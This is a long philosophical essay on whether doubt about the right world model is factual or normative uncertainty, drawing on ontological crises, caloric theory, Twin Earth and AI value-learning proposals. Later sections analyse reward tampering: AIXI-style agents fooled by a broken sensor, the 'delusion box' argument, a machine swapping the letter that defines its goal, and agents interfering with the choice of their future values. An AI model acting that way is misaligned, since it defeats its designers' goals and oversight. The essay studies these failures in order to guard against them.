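# Is uncertainty about the right world model uncertainty about facts or about one's own goals?

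## What the question is and how the answer changes a choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, where an agent is any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. To choose well, an agent needs some ontology, or world model, which is its picture of the things and processes that make up the world and of how the world responds to its actions. Goals are usually defined in terms of this model. Wanting to please God, for example, makes sense only if God exists, and wanting to keep the atoms in a room moving at a certain average speed makes sense only if atoms exist.

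Ontologies change, however, and for long periods people may not know which of several is right. It is unclear whether an agent in that position lacks a fact about the world or no longer knows what it wants. The difference matters in practice, because two agents with the same evidence and the same stated goal may have reason to act differently if one is unsure about the world and the other is unsure about its goal.

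### Utilities, credences and expected utility

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, combines an agent's utilities with its credences. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and these numbers represent how strongly the agent prefers some outcomes to others. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, such as 0.7 that it will rain. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the act will lead to that outcome. According to the theory, the agent should choose an act with the highest expected utility.

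The philosopher Frank Jackson devised a case in 1991 that illustrates the method. A doctor, Jill, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns a utility of 100 to a complete cure, 90 to a partial cure and −100 to death. Drugs B and C then each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, compared with 90 for drug A. Jill should therefore prescribe drug A, even though she is certain that one of the other two would do better.

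The best choice depends on how much the outcomes differ in utility, not only on how they rank. If a partial cure had a utility of −50, it would still rank between a complete cure and death, but drug A would score below the gamble on B or C.

Such distances are usually defined in terms of gambles. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) sets out the standard definition. The step from a bad outcome to a middling one is as large as the step from the middling one to a good one if a guarantee of the middling outcome is exactly as good as an even chance of the other two. If an agent ranks all gambles consistently (John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known list of conditions), some utility function reproduces the whole ranking. The ranking fixes everything about that function except its zero and unit, so if U represents the agent's preferences, then so does kU + m,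 for any number m and any k greater than zero. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ in their zero and in the size of a degree, but they agree on which of two rises in temperature is larger, and by what ratio.

### Ontological crises

All of this assumes a fixed list of outcomes for the utility function to rank. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early account of what goes wrong when a machine revises its model of the world and that list changes.

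De Blanc imagines an agent that models the world with classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Its designers can specify that goal easily, because in the agent's ontology the temperature of a region depends on the movement of the atoms in it. The utility function takes a description of moving atoms and returns a number. If a quantum ontology replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer clearly defined or basic objects, and the new ontology may not refer to them at all. The agent can still describe the region in great detail, but its utility function can't take any part of that description as input.

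An agent is in an ontological crisis when its goal is defined in terms of an ontology that it no longer accepts. In de Blanc's notation, the utility function U assigns numbers to states of the old ontology, O₀, but has no values for states of the new one, O₁, which the agent now considers more accurate. If U assigned zero to every state of O₁, the agent would be indifferent between them, but an agent in crisis doesn't yet have any attitude to them. De Blanc concluded that the agent must resolve the crisis before it can plan towards its goal, and he proposed a method for translating U into the new ontology.

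People can find themselves in the same position. *Ontological Crisis*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. Such a person's aims may suddenly look obsolete or even nonsensical, and the person then has to rebuild their preferences around the new view of the world.

In both examples the change of mind is already complete. The same is true of Colthurst's (2013) retelling, where a robot wakes up to find that a different set of states describes the universe better. But an agent may spend a long time giving some credence to each of several ontologies, and it has to act in the meantime. De Blanc expected that in practice an agent would hold a probability distribution over many ontologies, and that its programmer would specify utilities on one of them and use a procedure to carry those utilities over to the rest.

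He also noticed that this arrangement gives the agent two kinds of uncertainty, one about which model is correct and one about which state the world is in within a model. He suggested that one might want to abolish the distinction by writing a single model and giving utilities to only some of its states, so that the agent would have to extend the utility function to the others. All of the agent's uncertainty about the world would then be about which state it is in. But some states would still have no utility, and the agent would have to either find out what they are worth or decide it.

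### Three answers

The dispute is over whether the agent finds this out or decides it. On one view, the agent's doubt is factual (also called empirical) uncertainty, meaning that its goal is fixed but it does not know how the world is. On another view, the doubt is normative uncertainty, meaning that the agent does not know what is worth valuing or doing, and would not know even if it had all the facts. A third possibility is indeterminacy, in which no fact settles what the goal requires in the unfamiliar ontology, so there is nothing for the agent to be ignorant of.

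De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent fits any of these descriptions. Perhaps it wanted a certain condition of the region all along, and has only learned from quantum physics what that condition consists of. Perhaps it now has to ask whether the quantum counterpart of temperature deserves the value it used to place on moving atoms. Or perhaps several quantum quantities fit the instruction equally well, and nothing the designers said or intended favours one of them.

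### Weights and a common scale

Suppose that the agent wants to apply expected utility across the two ontologies. For each act it works out one utility on the supposition that O₀ is right and another on the supposition that O₁ is right, and then it takes a weighted average:

expected utility of an act = p₀ × U₀(act) + p₁ × U₁(act)

The formula needs two inputs. One is a set of weights, p₀ and p₁, which here are the agent's credences in the two ontologies. The other is a common scale, with a shared zero and unit, that makes numbers from U₀ and U₁ comparable. An agent can have either input without the other. A physicist may have well-founded credences in two theories and no idea how to compare what is at stake under each, while someone who knows exactly how much two possible prizes are worth may have no idea which one is in the box.

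The difficulty comes from the unit in which U₁ is measured. Multiplying every number in U₁ by the same positive constant doesn't change how U₁ ranks the acts. For example, halving 40 and 10 gives 20 and 5, and the first is still larger. The ranking of gambles also stays the same, because every expected value is multiplied by the same constant. Taken alone, the rescaled function therefore represents the same preferences as the original. But in the weighted average, multiplying U₁ by a constant greater than 1 gives O₁ more influence, just as a higher credence in O₁ would.

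A pair of theories from MacAskill and colleagues illustrates the reversal. The agent has a credence of one half in each. One theory gives three options the values 10, 9 and 0, and its rival gives them 0, 90 and 100. Averaging these numbers as given yields 5, 49.5 and 50, so the last option wins narrowly. Dividing the rival's numbers by ten gives 0, 9 and 10 without changing the theory's content, since the options keep their order and the gaps between them keep their proportions. The averages are then 5, 9 and 5, and the middle option wins easily.

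Adding a constant to U₁ changes the score of every act by the same amount, so it cannot change which act scores highest. For a choice among given acts, a common scale therefore needs a common unit but not a common zero.

Makers of thermometers once had a similar problem. Fenby's *Heat* (1987) recounts that thermometers of the mid-eighteenth century came with more than a dozen scales attached. The three scales that survived into the next century rested on two fixed points, which eventually became the melting and boiling points of water. Anyone could put two thermometers in the same melting ice, then in the same boiling water, and work out how to convert between their scales. Two utility functions from different ontologies can be compared this way only if some outcomes have the same value on both, and it is not obvious that such outcomes always exist.

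### Heat as a fluid and heat as motion

Until the second half of the nineteenth century, for example, there were broadly two ontologies of heat. In one, heat is a substance, which many people in the late eighteenth century took to be a weightless fluid called caloric, and in the other, it is the motion of the particles of ordinary matter. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described this division in their 1783 memoir on heat, in a passage that the Société Chimique de France reproduces. They seem to have disagreed themselves. Fenby reports that Lavoisier preferred the view that heat is a substance, and infers that the memoir's hypothesis of heat as motion was Laplace's.

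They nevertheless shared an instrument, the ice calorimeter, which measures quantities of heat. Like the Scottish chemist Joseph Black before them, they held that one can measure heat regardless of what it is. Black's results support this. He leaned towards the material view, but his average value for the heat needed to melt ice corresponds to 5.9 kilojoules per mole, close to the modern value of 6.0.

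Friction was harder to explain with the fluid theory. Benjamin Thompson, Count Rumford, noticed the heat of the metal while supervising the boring of cannon at the arsenal in Munich. *An Inquiry concerning the Source of the Heat* (1798) describes how horses turned a 113-pound brass cylinder against a blunt steel borer. After half an hour and 960 turns, the cylinder had warmed from 60 to 130 degrees Fahrenheit, but the borer had scraped off only 837 grains of metal, about one part in 948 of the cylinder's weight. When Rumford enclosed the cylinder in a box of cold water, the water boiled after two and a half hours. If the heat had come from a change in the metal, the supply should have dwindled as he repeated the experiment, but he found no sign of this. *Heat is a Form of Motion*, an abridged text under the name Thompson, gives his conclusion. He argued that anything an isolated body can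 keep supplying without limit cannot be a material substance, and he found it extremely difficult to conceive of heat as anything except motion.

Suppose an agent values heat and wants as much of it as possible. It has credence 0.7 that heat is a conserved fluid and 0.3 that heat is motion. It can choose between two acts, whose yields are measured with a calorimeter. Act A, which might be burning a load of wood, yields 10 units of heat on either theory. Act B is running a friction machine. It yields 2 units if heat is a fluid, since rubbing can then only release what the metal already contains, and 40 units if heat is motion, since the machine then turns the work of the horses driving it into heat for as long as they walk.

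| | Heat is a fluid (credence 0.7) | Heat is motion (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Act A | 10 | 10 |
| Act B (friction machine) | 2 | 40 |

All these numbers are assumptions, and the example simplifies the history. In Fenby's account, supporters of both theories commonly assumed that heat is conserved, so conservation was not unique to the fluid theory. Rumford was also not recommending friction as a source of warmth, and he remarked that one could get more heat by burning the horse's fodder.

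The table gives quantities of heat. The agent needs utilities to choose, and it can derive them from the quantities in more than one way.

Suppose first that a calorimeter unit counts equally on both theories. Act A then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10, and act B has 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 40 = 13.4, so the agent should run the friction machine.

Suppose instead that only a fluid would count as heat. If heat is motion, the world contains none of what the agent wants, and both acts are worth nothing to it. Act A scores 0.7 × 10 = 7 and act B scores 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so the agent should burn the wood. Its credences and the predicted readings are the same as before.

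Intermediate positions are also possible. Suppose a unit of motion-heat is worth c units of fluid-heat. Act A then scores 7 + 3c and act B scores 1.4 + 12c, so B scores higher only when c exceeds 5.6/9, or about 0.62. The agent chooses B when c is 1, but chooses A when c is 0.5, by 8.5 to 7.4. Halving the value of motion-heat therefore reverses the combined ranking, even though B still beats A by four to one on the motion theory.

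More generally, act B is better when the exchange rate c, multiplied by the odds on motion (the credence in motion divided by the credence in a fluid), exceeds 8/30. A beats B by 8 units if heat is a fluid, and B beats A by 30 if heat is motion. Because the condition depends only on this product, doubling c affects the choice between these two acts in the same way as doubling the odds on motion, and an observer who sees only the choice cannot tell which the agent has done.

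But evidence affects the two kinds of agent very differently. If calorimeter units count equally, B becomes the better act once the credence in motion passes 8/38, or about 0.21, and an experiment like Rumford's could easily raise an agent's credence above that. If only a fluid counts, no such experiment will move the agent to B, because A is better at every credence in motion short of certainty, and at certainty both acts score zero.

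### Setting the scale by rule

An agent that cannot say what c is can fall back on normalization, a rule that puts separate utility functions on a common scale when the functions themselves don't provide one. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed such a rule in 2000 for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Under his rule, they should treat the best available option in any given choice as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad.

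In the heat example, if heat is a fluid, the rule gives A, the best act, a score of 1 and B, the worst, a score of 0. If heat is motion, the scores are reversed. The expected scores are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, so the agent should choose A. The rule treats a gap of 8 units on the fluid theory as equal to a gap of 30 units on the motion theory, which makes c equal to 8/30, or about 0.27. The large yield that made the friction machine attractive no longer affects the choice. With only two acts, each theory has a single gap, and the rule makes the two gaps equal, so the agent follows the theory it finds more likely.

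Adding a third act can change the agent's choice between A and B, even if the agent would never take the third act. Act D uses a faulty apparatus and, again by stipulation, would lose 20 units if heat is a fluid and gain 10 if heat is motion. The agent has no reason to choose D, since A is better if heat is a fluid and just as good if heat is motion. But D widens the fluid theory's range of values from 8 units to 30, the same as the motion theory's, and so raises c to 1. Act B now scores 0.7 × 22/30 + 0.3 × 1, or about 0.81, against 0.7 for A, so the agent switches from A to B.

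The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this sort of dependence against Lockhart's rule. The rule trades the same two theories off differently in different situations, and over a series of choices this can leave an agent worse off, according to every theory it takes seriously, than an available alternative would have. It is also unclear why one should equalize the best and the worst in particular. The economist Amartya Sen discussed a parallel rule for combining different people's preferences and pointed out that other rules are just as symmetrical, such as one that sets the value of the worst alternative at 0 and the sum of all the alternatives' values at 1. MacAskill and colleagues agree with the criticism and prefer to equalize the variance of each theory's values, a measure of how widely they are spread. They treat a rule of this kind as a way to reach a decision when theories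 are not comparable. That seems the right way to understand the 0.7 and 0.3 above, which give the agent something to act on but are not evidence that motion-heat is really worth about a quarter as much as fluid-heat.

### What each answer would have to supply

If an agent's doubt is factual, the agent has one goal, and c is part of that goal's content. If the goal concerns whatever the calorimeter measures, c = 1 and the agent should choose B, whereas if it concerns only a fluid, c = 0 and the agent should choose A. Ordinary expected utility is enough in either case. But which goal the agent had all along is a question for theories of reference, which explain how a word such as "heat" comes to refer to one thing and not another.

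Under normative uncertainty, the agent does not know whether heat is worth having if it turns out to be motion. It can treat this doubt like doubts about physics, by assigning credences to rival accounts of value and taking an expectation over them. Suppose it gives equal credence to an account on which c is 1 and one on which c is 0, whatever the physics turns out to be. The average value of c is then 0.5, and A has the higher expected value, 8.5 to B's 7.4. An agent with the same beliefs about heat but a settled c of 1 would choose B. The averaging assumes, however, that a unit of fluid-heat is worth the same on both accounts. That assumption needs an argument, because doubling all the numbers in either account would not change which choices it implies.

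If the goal is indeterminate, c has no true value for the agent to discover. There are only admissible ways of making the goal precise, called sharpenings. Act B is best on sharpenings that put c above 0.62, and act A is best on those that put it below. The agent keeps its credences of 0.7 and 0.3 about the nature of heat, but it has none about c, because there is no fact about c's value.

The table lists what each answer appears to supply. Every entry can be challenged, and the case for each answer depends largely on whether its entries are correct.

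| If the doubt is... | Does the answer supply weights? | Does it supply a common scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Factual uncertainty | Yes: credences about how the world is | Yes: a single goal has a single unit, once it is clear what the goal is about |
| Normative uncertainty | Yes: credences about the world and about what is worth valuing | Not by itself: each account of value has its own unit, so the agent needs a comparison or a normalization |
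| Indeterminacy | Only in part: credences about the world, but none over the sharpenings of the goal | Not a unique one: each sharpening has its own, and nothing selects among them |

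## The case that it is factual uncertainty, because a goal is about what its terms refer to

An agent that gives up its old ontology also gives up the descriptions it used for its goal. If the goal consisted of those descriptions, the agent would lose the goal too. Externalism can avoid that result because it holds that what a term or thought is about depends partly on the world, not only on what the thinker believes. If externalism is true of goals, an agent can want something for years while being badly wrong about its nature, and a better ontology corrects the agent's beliefs about the thing it already wanted.

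### Water on two planets

The best-known argument for externalism is a thought experiment about words. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and seas has a long chemical formula, shortened to XYZ, instead of H₂O. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell the two liquids apart, and XYZ quenches thirst just as well. English speakers on Twin Earth call it "water". Visitors from Earth would at first assume that the word meant the same on both planets, and would correct themselves once they had analysed the liquid.

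Putnam then moved the story back to about 1750, when neither planet had the chemistry to tell the difference. Oscar₁ lives on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth, and they can have exactly the same feelings, thoughts and inner monologue. In Putnam's view, Oscar₁'s word "water" still applied to H₂O and Oscar₂'s to XYZ, although their scientists would need about fifty more years to discover this. A speaker's mental state therefore does not by itself determine what the speaker's words apply to.

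This is because people teach such words by pointing at samples. Someone points to a glass and says "this is water", presupposing that the liquid in it is the same as most of what the community has called water. The word then applies to anything that is the same liquid as the sample. Whether two samples are the same liquid is a scientific question, which may take indefinitely long to answer. A person in 1750 who called a flask of XYZ "water" would have wrongly taken it to be the same liquid as the contents of Lake Michigan. By 1850 people could have corrected the mistake without changing the meaning of the word. If the presupposition is false, for instance because the glass contains gin, the speaker would withdraw the definition, and what Putnam called a "fallback" condition applies instead.

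The philosopher Saul Kripke reached a similar account independently, in lectures he gave in January 1970 and published in 1972 as *Naming and Necessity*. He imagined that an optical illusion, common in gold-mining areas, makes gold look yellow when it is really blue. People who discovered this would conclude that gold is blue, not that gold does not exist. Iron pyrites, however, has the marks by which people first recognized gold, but it is not gold. Kripke concluded that such marks fix the reference of a word without giving its meaning. They help speakers pick out a kind of thing, and the word then applies to that kind even if the marks turn out to be inaccurate. He treated heat the same way. People picked it out by the sensation it causes, and then discovered that the motion of molecules causes that sensation.

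### From words to desires

Suppose Oscar₁ is thirsty in 1750 and wants water. If his word "water" refers to H₂O, it is natural to think that the desire he expresses with it is also for H₂O, although he could not have described it that way. When chemists later worked out the composition of water, people who wanted water gained a belief about it but still wanted the same stuff.

People's reactions to tests support this extension. A buyer who wants gold and learns that her nugget is pyrites concludes that she does not have what she wanted, not that the test has changed what she wants. Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were exactly the same. If he had ordered an elm for his garden and received a beech, he would still have the wrong tree, and an expert could have told him so.

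People seem to discover regularly that they were wrong about the thing they were pursuing. This would be impossible on the rival view, which holds that the content of a desire is the thinker's whole conception of its object. That view also implies that two people with different theories of water could never want the same thing.

This reasoning applies to the designers of de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent, but less clearly to the agent itself. The designers' word "temperature" refers to temperature because of their contact with warm and cold things and with other speakers. A function that takes a list of atoms and returns a number has no such contact unless somebody designs the agent to provide it.

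### One utility function for every ontology

The externalist view of goals leads to a simple rule for assigning utilities. Let w be one way the world might turn out to be, described in full, including its ontology and the results of whatever the agent does. Let R(w) be what the term in the agent's goal refers to if w is the actual world. Then

U(w) = the amount of R(w) in w

If the lakes hold H₂O, R(w) is H₂O, and if they hold XYZ, R(w) is XYZ. The agent's one utility function assigns a value in each case, so the agent doesn't have to translate it from the old ontology to the new. The agent can maximize expected utility as usual, with each w as a possible outcome. If the term refers to nothing in w, as "God" would in a world without one, the amount is zero whatever the agent does, so w doesn't affect the choice. The term may also have no single definite referent, and the case for indeterminacy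 starts from that possibility.

As an example, take a chemist who wants as much drinking water as possible and gives a credence of one half to each theory of what water is. She can use one of two stills to recover it from brine. The yields in litres are invented:

| | Water is H₂O (credence 0.5) | Water is XYZ (credence 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Still A | 10 | 4 |
| Still B | 6 | 10 |

Still A has an expected utility of 5 + 2 = 7 and still B has 3 + 5 = 8, so she should use still B. Her doubt about chemistry enters the calculation just as doubt about the weather would.

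Both columns should count. If the second column describes the actual world, her word "water" refers to XYZ and always did, so the 10 litres in that column are 10 litres of what she wants. Counting only the H₂O column, on the grounds that water is in fact H₂O, would give 5 for still A and 3 for still B, and would wrongly reverse the choice.

### How a necessary truth can be uncertain

The mistake is tempting because of a further claim that Kripke made, that if water is H₂O, it is necessarily H₂O. A substance on some imaginary planet that looked and tasted like water but had a different structure would be "fool's water". He based the claim on the idea of a rigid designator, which *Putnam on Natural-Kind Terms* defines as a term that picks out the same object in every possible world where that object exists, and never picks out anything else. If "water" and "H₂O" both behave like this and pick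 out the same substance, no possible world contains water that isn't H₂O. (Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame object that Kripke never explained what rigidity amounts to for a general term, as opposed to a proper name.)

The chemist's credences then look puzzling. Her credence that water is XYZ is one half, but if water is H₂O, it is not XYZ in any possible world.

The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that credences require a different way of connecting sentences with possibilities. Chalmers, in *Probability and Propositions*, uses a literary mystery. In the 1980s somebody calling herself Wanda Tinasky wrote witty letters to newspapers in Northern California, and many readers suspected the novelist Thomas Pynchon. In 1998 the English professor Don Foster compared the letters with the writings of an obscure poet, Tom Hawkins, and found striking similarities. Suppose that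 Foster began with a credence of 0.5 in each candidate, and that the similarities had a probability of 0.99 if Hawkins was the author and 0.01 if he was not. By Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising credences, his credence in Hawkins should rise to

(0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.99

This is ordinary good reasoning. But on the view that Chalmers calls referentialism, the object of a belief depends only on the things the belief is about. On that view, if Tinasky was Hawkins, the belief that Tinasky is Hawkins is the same as the belief that Hawkins is Hawkins. Foster was certain of that from the start, so no evidence could have made him more confident. Chalmers notes that scientists used the same kind of reasoning as Foster to confirm that water is H₂O.

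Two-dimensional semantics resolves the puzzle by giving each possible world two jobs. A world can be the one that speakers actually live in, which determines what their words refer to. It can also be one that they merely describe, using words whose reference is already settled. For the sentence "water is H₂O", the two jobs give a table:

| | Said of the H₂O world | Said of the XYZ world |
|---|---|---|
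| If the H₂O world is actual | True | True |
| If the XYZ world is actual | False | False |

The sentence is necessary if the H₂O world is actual, because it is true in every cell of the top row. It is uncertain because the chemist doesn't know which row she is in. Her credences concern the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where the same world determines both what the words mean and what the facts are. On that diagonal, the sentence is true in one world and false in the other. The utility function U(w) also uses only the diagonal, since it measures how much w contains of what the term refers to if w is actual.

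Chalmers calls the function that follows the diagonal a primary intension, and the function that follows the row for the actual world a secondary intension. R is the primary intension of the term in the agent's goal. To find R's value for a given w, one describes w in neutral language, without using "water" or any other word whose reference is in question, and marks the agent's place in it. The value is whatever a well-informed reasoner who accepted that description would take water to be. For the XYZ world, the description would mention a clear liquid in the lakes around the agent, its molecular structure and the agent's dealings with it, and the reasoner would conclude that water is XYZ.

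R can give a complete utility function only if two conditions hold. First, a full neutral description of a world must settle what the term refers to in that world. Chalmers thinks there is good reason to accept this but does not argue for it at that point. Second, the set of worlds must include everything the agent gives some credence to. He believes it does, and adds that if it doesn't, one can replace possible worlds with a broader class of "scenarios", which are possible as far as an ideal reasoner can tell. The second condition matters for ontological uncertainty because some rival ontologies might turn out to be impossible.

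*Frege's puzzle and the objects of credence* (Chalmers 2011), the published version, develops the account in terms of scenarios. Defenders of referentialism have answered that the familiar replies to older puzzles about names work just as well for credences, and Chalmers replied to them in *Referentialism and the objects of credence*. The chemist's decision doesn't depend on who is right, because her calculation requires only that a rational person can be unsure whether water is H₂O, a fact both sides have to account for.

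### Goals in a sealed envelope

Two proposals for designing artificial agents give them a goal that is fixed but unknown to them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines writing a set of values on a piece of paper, sealing it in an envelope, and giving a machine the final goal of realizing whatever values are described inside. The machine does not know what is written, but it can assign probabilities to different possibilities, using what it knows about the sorts of things people write. It has a reason to learn more, because it can pursue almost any goal better once it knows what the goal is. As it learns, it revises its beliefs about what its final goal requires, but the goal stays the same. *Superintelligence 21*, a post for an online reading group on the book, compares the machine to someone who wants to help a friend but does not know what the friend needs.

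For each possible world w, the machine multiplies the utility that each candidate function U gives to w by the probability that U is the function described in the envelope if w is actual, then adds the products. It weights each world's total by the probability of that world given the act, and the sum of these weighted totals is the act's score. Bostrom remarks that if each world's description includes all the relevant facts, each candidate's probability within a world is one or zero. Exactly one function then applies in each world, just as R(w) is exactly one substance.

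Bostrom expects such a machine to go through something like scientific revolutions, and perhaps ontological crises, while being guided by an essentially unchanging final value that it understands better and better. He says that how to achieve this is an open question. One difficulty is that the machine can only consider worlds that its designers have allowed for. Nineteenth-century scientists who listed the possible worlds using their own physics would probably have left out curved spacetime and the many-worlds version of quantum theory. Bostrom suggests that the ideal might be an open-ended ontology that the machine could extend itself.

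The book also describes an earlier proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which is close to Kripke's account of reference. Yudkowsky's machine has the goal of bringing about some property F, about which it knows very little at first. When its programmers talk about "friendliness", it takes them to be trying to convey information about F. It treats their statements as evidence about F, not as its definition, so it can correct them, as chemists corrected earlier beliefs about water. *Superintelligence 21* contrasts this machine with one that learns from rewards, which might aim to hear the word "friendly" as often as possible. Yudkowsky's machine would gain nothing by tricking anyone into saying the word, since the trick would only make the word worse evidence about F.

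The same distinction explains the warning that the goal must refer to the letter in the envelope as it was at a particular moment. If the goal is instead to realize whatever the letter describes at any given time, the machine can succeed by replacing the letter with one that is easier to satisfy.

Daniel Dewey had put forward the underlying idea in "Learning What to Value" (2011). As LessWrong's *Value learning* quotes the proposal, designers would give the agent a pool of possible utility functions, along with a rule that assigns each a probability in the light of the agent's history of actions and observations. Dewey's candidates assign utilities to complete histories of this kind. For each possible history h, the agent calculates

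V(h) = the sum, over every U in the pool, of P(U given h) × U(h)

and then chooses the act with the highest expected V. V is itself a single utility function over histories, so an agent that is uncertain about its goal behaves like one that is certain of V.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, treats learning values as quite distinct from learning facts, because an agent that is learning values already has some. He worries that its current values may give it a motive to interfere with the choice of its future ones. This concern applies to agents whose goals change. In Bostrom's and Dewey's designs, only the agent's beliefs about its goal change, so learning about the goal is learning facts.

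Neither scheme explains where a common scale comes from. Dewey's formula adds the candidates' utilities without first putting them on the same scale. Bostrom says in a note that one must be able to compare and average the candidates' utilities, and that this is problematic in general. He also compares the machine to a barge pulled by several tugboats, where each tugboat stands for a hypothesis about the final value and its engine power corresponds to the hypothesis's probability. This comparison leaves out the scale, since under his formula a tugboat's pull also depends on its hypothesis's unit of utility.

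Suppose the machine thinks it equally likely that the goal in the letter is to minimize suffering or to maximize returns to shareholders, two of the possibilities Bostrom mentions. One act would prevent 10 units of suffering and another would earn £1,000 for shareholders, and neither would affect the other value. If the machine counts money in pounds, the first act scores 5 and the second 500. If it counts in thousands of pounds, the second scores only 0.5 and the first is better. The machine's uncertainty is entirely factual, and opening the envelope would end it, but would not settle what exchange rate the machine should have used beforehand. So a factual question with one right answer does not guarantee a common unit. The chemist's goal seems to have one because litres measure water on both of her theories.

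### Wanting the substance or wanting what it does

Lecture notes from the University of Washington point out that the Twin Earth argument depends on the intuition that XYZ is not water. Someone may reject that intuition and hold that people want whatever plays the role of water, meaning a clear liquid that fills lakes and quenches thirst. Putnam considered and rejected a theory of this sort, on which "water" has a constant meaning but applies to different liquids in different worlds. *Externalism without Essentialism*, a preprint, argues that he was not entitled to his own intuition. It says the intuition needs Kripke's claims about essences, from which Putnam later distanced himself, and that those claims do not fit how scientists classify things.

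For desires, the role reading is often more plausible. If Oscar₁ is thirsty and somebody offers him two litres of H₂O or three litres of XYZ, he seems to have no reason to prefer the H₂O. Other desires are for a particular thing. A man who wants his grandmother's ring does not want a perfect copy, even if he would never notice the difference.

The externalist can accept this variety. In the case of the chemist's stills, both readings give the same utilities on the diagonal, and so the same choice. In the world where the lakes hold H₂O, H₂O is both the substance she has been calling water and the liquid that plays the role, and in the other world the same is true of XYZ. The readings differ only when one world contains both the original substance and a lookalike, as in the offer to Oscar₁. Even then, each reading gives a definite utility function, and neither requires the agent to change its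 goal when its ontology changes.

The objection therefore does not refute the main claim, but it shows that externalism about words does not determine which of the two goals a person has. A person who has never had to choose between water and a lookalike may have no settled preference. Learning more chemistry will not give them one, so a doubt about which goal to pursue would not be a doubt about chemistry.

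### What counts and how much it is worth

A theory of reference can explain why XYZ counts as water for the chemist if it fills her lakes. But her choice also depends on how much a litre of XYZ is worth compared with a litre of H₂O, and U(w) doesn't determine that until someone decides how to measure an "amount".

The chemist could count molecules instead of litres. Suppose that an XYZ molecule is ten times as heavy as an H₂O molecule, which is plausible given its long formula. Since nobody can tell the liquids apart in ordinary conditions, a litre of each should weigh the same, so a litre of XYZ contains a tenth as many molecules. If the unit is the number of molecules in a litre of H₂O, still A now scores 5 + 0.2 = 5.2 and still B scores 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. She should then switch to still A, although her word refers to the same things as before and her credences have not changed.

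Her earlier choices cannot show which measure is right, because within either world the two measures differ only in their unit. She never had to compare a quantity in one world with one in the other until she became unsure which world she was in.

Kripke came close to this point. He was willing to say that heat is the motion of molecules, but he set temperature aside because of the question of how to set its scale. His example of the metre suggests one reply for the externalist. People can fix the reference of "one metre" by pointing to a particular stick, then use that length to describe situations in which the stick would have been longer or shorter. In the same way, an agent's goal could include its own unit, such as the litre, and apply it in every world. This works if the goal specifies litres, but wanting as much water as possible does not by itself specify litres or molecules.

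A better reply appeals to the agent's preferences over gambles, which decision theory uses to define utilities. The chemist could be offered a choice between one litre if water turns out to be H₂O and some number of litres if it turns out to be XYZ. She considers the two theories equally likely, so if she is indifferent when both prizes are one litre, she values a litre equally in both worlds. If she would need ten litres of XYZ to match one of H₂O, she is in effect counting molecules. Somebody who wants water to drink would be indifferent between the one-litre prizes, because a litre quenches the same thirst in both worlds, and B is still the right choice for them.

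The answer is easy because thirst is the same in both worlds. The chemist can use it as her unit because she wants the water for what it does. An agent that valued water for its own sake, as the agent in the heat example values heat, could not use thirst this way. It might still have definite preferences between such gambles, and ordinary expected utility would then apply to it too. But those preferences would be a further fact about the agent that could not be derived from any theory of reference.

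## Goals that every candidate world model can evaluate

The designers of an artificial agent can fix how value in one ontology compares with value in another by defining the agent's goal over something that every candidate ontology contains or can be mapped to. The agent then has one utility function with one unit and only has to learn which ontology is correct, so its uncertainty is about facts. But the choice of this shared domain also commits the agent to a view of what matters, and that view varies greatly between proposals.

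### Percepts and rewards

The simplest option is to define goals over the agent's percepts, meaning what it receives through its sensors. De Blanc points out that the set of possible percept sequences stays the same when the rest of an ontology changes. A camera can produce the same range of images whether the world consists of atoms or of fields.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter built a goal of this kind into AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. As Hibbard explains in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), each of AIXI's candidate world models is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and returns its observations, which include a numerical reward. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2 to the power −L, so shorter programs get more weight. AIXI drops any program that fails to reproduce its observations so far. For each plan,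 it takes the weighted average of the future reward under the remaining programs. The programs may describe very different universes, but they all output rewards on the same scale, so AIXI can average them without deciding how to convert value in one universe into value in another.

If the agent in the heat example received the calorimeter reading as its reward, c would be 1 and the agent would run the friction machine. A broken calorimeter that always showed 40 would satisfy its goal just as well.

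De Blanc objects to percept-based goals for this reason. The people who build an agent care about what it changes in the world, but the reward is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate it. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made this worry more precise in 2011 with the "delusion box", an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. In Hibbard's account of their argument, rewards run from 0 to 1, and the agent has some credence p that the box exists. Trying to use the box has an expected reward of at least p, since the box gives the maximum reward if it exists. Suppose working without the box earns an average of 0.8 if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. The expected reward of working without it is then at most 0.8p + (1 − p). Using the box is better once p exceeds about 0.83, and the agent can raise p by exploring.

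For an agent of this kind, any two worlds that look the same are equally good.

### Translating the goal into a new model

De Blanc's own method keeps the goal about the environment. He works with finite state models, in which the world is in one of a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The new state determines the probability of each sensor reading. The old and new models have different states, but the agent has the same actions and the same possible sensor readings in both.

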